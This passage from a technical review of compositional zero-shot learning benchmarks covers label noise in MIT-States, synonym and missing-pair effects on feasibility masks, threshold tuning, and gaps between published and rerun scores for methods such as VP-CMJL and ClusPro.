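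The workers chose from a list of attributes that the dataset pairs with that object. For an apple, the list had "green", "yellow" and "red" but not "black". They could also answer "none of the above" or "I don't know", which they did in 5% of cases.

The workers' first choice matched the dataset's label for 32% of the images, and one of their two choices matched it for 47%. The researchers had also mixed in 30 images with two obvious attributes to check that the workers were paying attention, and on those one of the two choices always matched. The researchers concluded that about 70% of the dataset's labels were noise and that it was unfit for evaluation.

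Later papers, *TOMCAT* (2025) and its successor *WARM-CAT*, state this more strongly, saying that about 70% of the labels are incorrect. The experiment doesn't show that, because a worker might choose "old" for an old, rusty truck labelled "rusty", and both labels would be correct.

But if most of the disagreements were of this kind, the dataset's label should often have been the worker's second choice. When the first choice didn't match the label, the second matched only about 22% of the time, and the researchers calculated that a random second choice would have matched about 15% of the time. Many labels are therefore probably wrong. The label was neither of the worker's choices for 53% of the images, but some of those labels may still be true, so the share of wrong labels may be well under 70%.

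The nouns can be wrong too, but this experiment didn't test them. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found a brown ceramic pot labelled "pierced bear", and they also judged the dataset too noisy for evaluation. *Focus-Consistent Multi-Level Aggregation for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) leaves the dataset out for the same reason.

Wrong labels probably make a prior look more useful than it is. The labels in MIT-States began as search engine queries, so even a wrong label is usually a plausible phrase. If a photograph of a pot is labelled as a bear, nothing in the image suggests that label, and a classifier can improve its guess only by favouring likely phrases.

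*WARM-CAT* provides a cleaned version of MIT-States that allows a rough check on how much this matters. The paper used an image-language model with 8 billion parameters to relabel the images, then removed pairs with very few images and images that matched their new labels poorly. This left about 14,000 of the original 53,753 images. Troika's AUC falls from 22.1 in the closed world to 7.2 in the open world on the original dataset, and from 36.3 to 11.6 on the cleaned one. It therefore keeps about a third of its AUC on either version, while CSP keeps 29% on the original and 22% on the cleaned one.

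Wrong labels are thus unlikely to be the main cause of the open-world drop. The comparison is only rough, because the cleaned version has fewer unseen test pairs (about 185 instead of 400) and more possible pairs (37,506 instead of 28,175). *WARM-CAT* takes the higher scores as evidence that the new labels are better, but removing images that match their labels poorly would raise scores anyway, since it also removes difficult images.

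### Synonyms, several true answers and missing pairs

Some benchmark errors are only differences in word choice. Liu and colleagues count it as a success that their method answers "damp basement" where their baseline answered "wet basement", and "tall tree" where the baseline answered "large tree". Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Visual Proxy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, likewise credit their method with telling a "large painting" from a "large picture". "Old" and "ancient" overlap in the same way, and Wang and colleagues note that a creek is also a stream.

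When two labels are synonyms, a mask can change the score without changing how well the program recognises images. Suppose a program chooses between "wet basement" and "damp basement" at random, and the label is always "damp basement". It scores 50%. Deleting "wet basement" raises the score to 100%, while deleting "damp basement" lowers it to zero, even though every answer still describes the image correctly. Synonyms can therefore exaggerate both the benefit and the harm of a mask. They also favour priors based on the dataset's own pairs, because these can reflect which word the labels tend to use. That may partly explain why FLM works much better with a list of seen pairs.

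Other photographs fit several descriptions with different meanings. Wang and colleagues mention a bottle labelled "broken" that is also small, and the baseline of Liu and colleagues is marked wrong for calling a standing zebra large. To score well on such images, a program has to guess which true description the label uses. A prior based on web text can help, because people probably search for broken bottles more often than small ones. The program then scores higher because the prior ruled out "small bottle", even though small bottles are feasible.

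Treating missing pairs as impossible predictably favours strict masks. When a filter deletes "wet apple", the benchmark has no photograph of one to reveal the mistake, and the program has one fewer distractor. Suppose that a quarter of the 26,213 pairs without images in MIT-States, about 6,550, are real things. GloVe keeps only 1,780 of the 26,213, so it would delete at least 4,770 real things. The benchmark would count all these deletions as correct, and there would be almost seven times as many of them as the 700 unseen pairs on which it can detect a mistake.

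### Thresholds tuned on validation pairs

Kim and colleagues and Mancini and colleagues tuned their thresholds on validation pairs from the same collection as the test pairs. The two sets share the same wording habits and gaps, so the thresholds suit the benchmark better than they would suit a new set of photographs. On UT-Zappos, the threshold also depends on very little data, with only 15 unseen validation pairs, so a single pair changes the share kept by almost 7 percentage points.

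Someone without labelled photographs of unseen pairs could tune the feasibility threshold on seen pairs. They would hide each seen pair in turn, compute its feasibility from the others, and choose a threshold that keeps, say, 95% of the hidden pairs. This would limit the loss of right answers, at least for pairs similar to those in training. But any number of wrong pairs could also pass the threshold, which might leave too many candidates for a weak recogniser.

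### Scores that later papers could not match

It is risky to judge a prior by comparing scores from different papers, because researchers who rerun a method often get lower scores than the published ones. One example is VP-CMJL, the method of Zhang, Yan and colleagues. It learns a vector among the image features for every attribute and object, combines these into vectors for pairs, and compares each photograph with them as well as with the names. Liu and colleagues reran it with its official code and published settings:

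| | S, published | S, rerun | U, published | U, rerun | AUC, published | AUC, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States, closed world | 51.8 | 45.8 | 52.6 | 52.2 | 23.3 | 20.1 |
| UT-Zappos, closed world | 71.9 | 63.0 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 47.9 | 37.5 |
| C-GQA, closed world | 46.0 | 45.3 | 40.2 | 38.2 | 16.3 | 15.1 |
| MIT-States, open world | 51.8 | 45.8 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| UT-Zappos, open world | 71.9 | 62.9 | 66.6 | 63.3 | 41.4 | 30.5 |
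| C-GQA, open world | 46.0 | 45.3 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

In the closed-world setting on MIT-States and UT-Zappos, the two versions have almost the same best unseen accuracy and differ almost entirely in seen accuracy. The cause is unclear. It could be a different random start, a different stopping point in training, or a setting that differs between the paper and the code.

Whether Shift by Analogy outperforms VP-CMJL depends on whether the comparison uses VP-CMJL's rerun or published scores. In the open-world setting on UT-Zappos, Shift by Analogy has an AUC of 35.4, 4.9 points above the rerun but 6.0 below the published score. On MIT-States, it leads the rerun by 1.3 points and ties with the published score.

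Liu and colleagues reproduced ClusPro, a method that uses clustered prototypes, from its description. They nearly matched its published closed-world results on UT-Zappos, with a best unseen accuracy of 75.4% against 76.0%. In the open world, they got only 47.6%, while *WARM-CAT* lists 66.2%. The feasibility filter is the most obvious thing that open-world testing adds, so a different filter or threshold is a likely explanation for the gap. On C-GQA, the rerun scored higher, with an open-world AUC of 4.1 against 3.0 in *WARM-CAT*.

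Comparisons within a single paper are safer. Kim and colleagues applied all three masks to the same trained models, so the models can't explain the differences in score. On MIT-States, replacing GloVe with FLM raised CSP's open-world AUC by 0.64, which is half the gap between the published and rerun scores of VP-CMJL on the same test.
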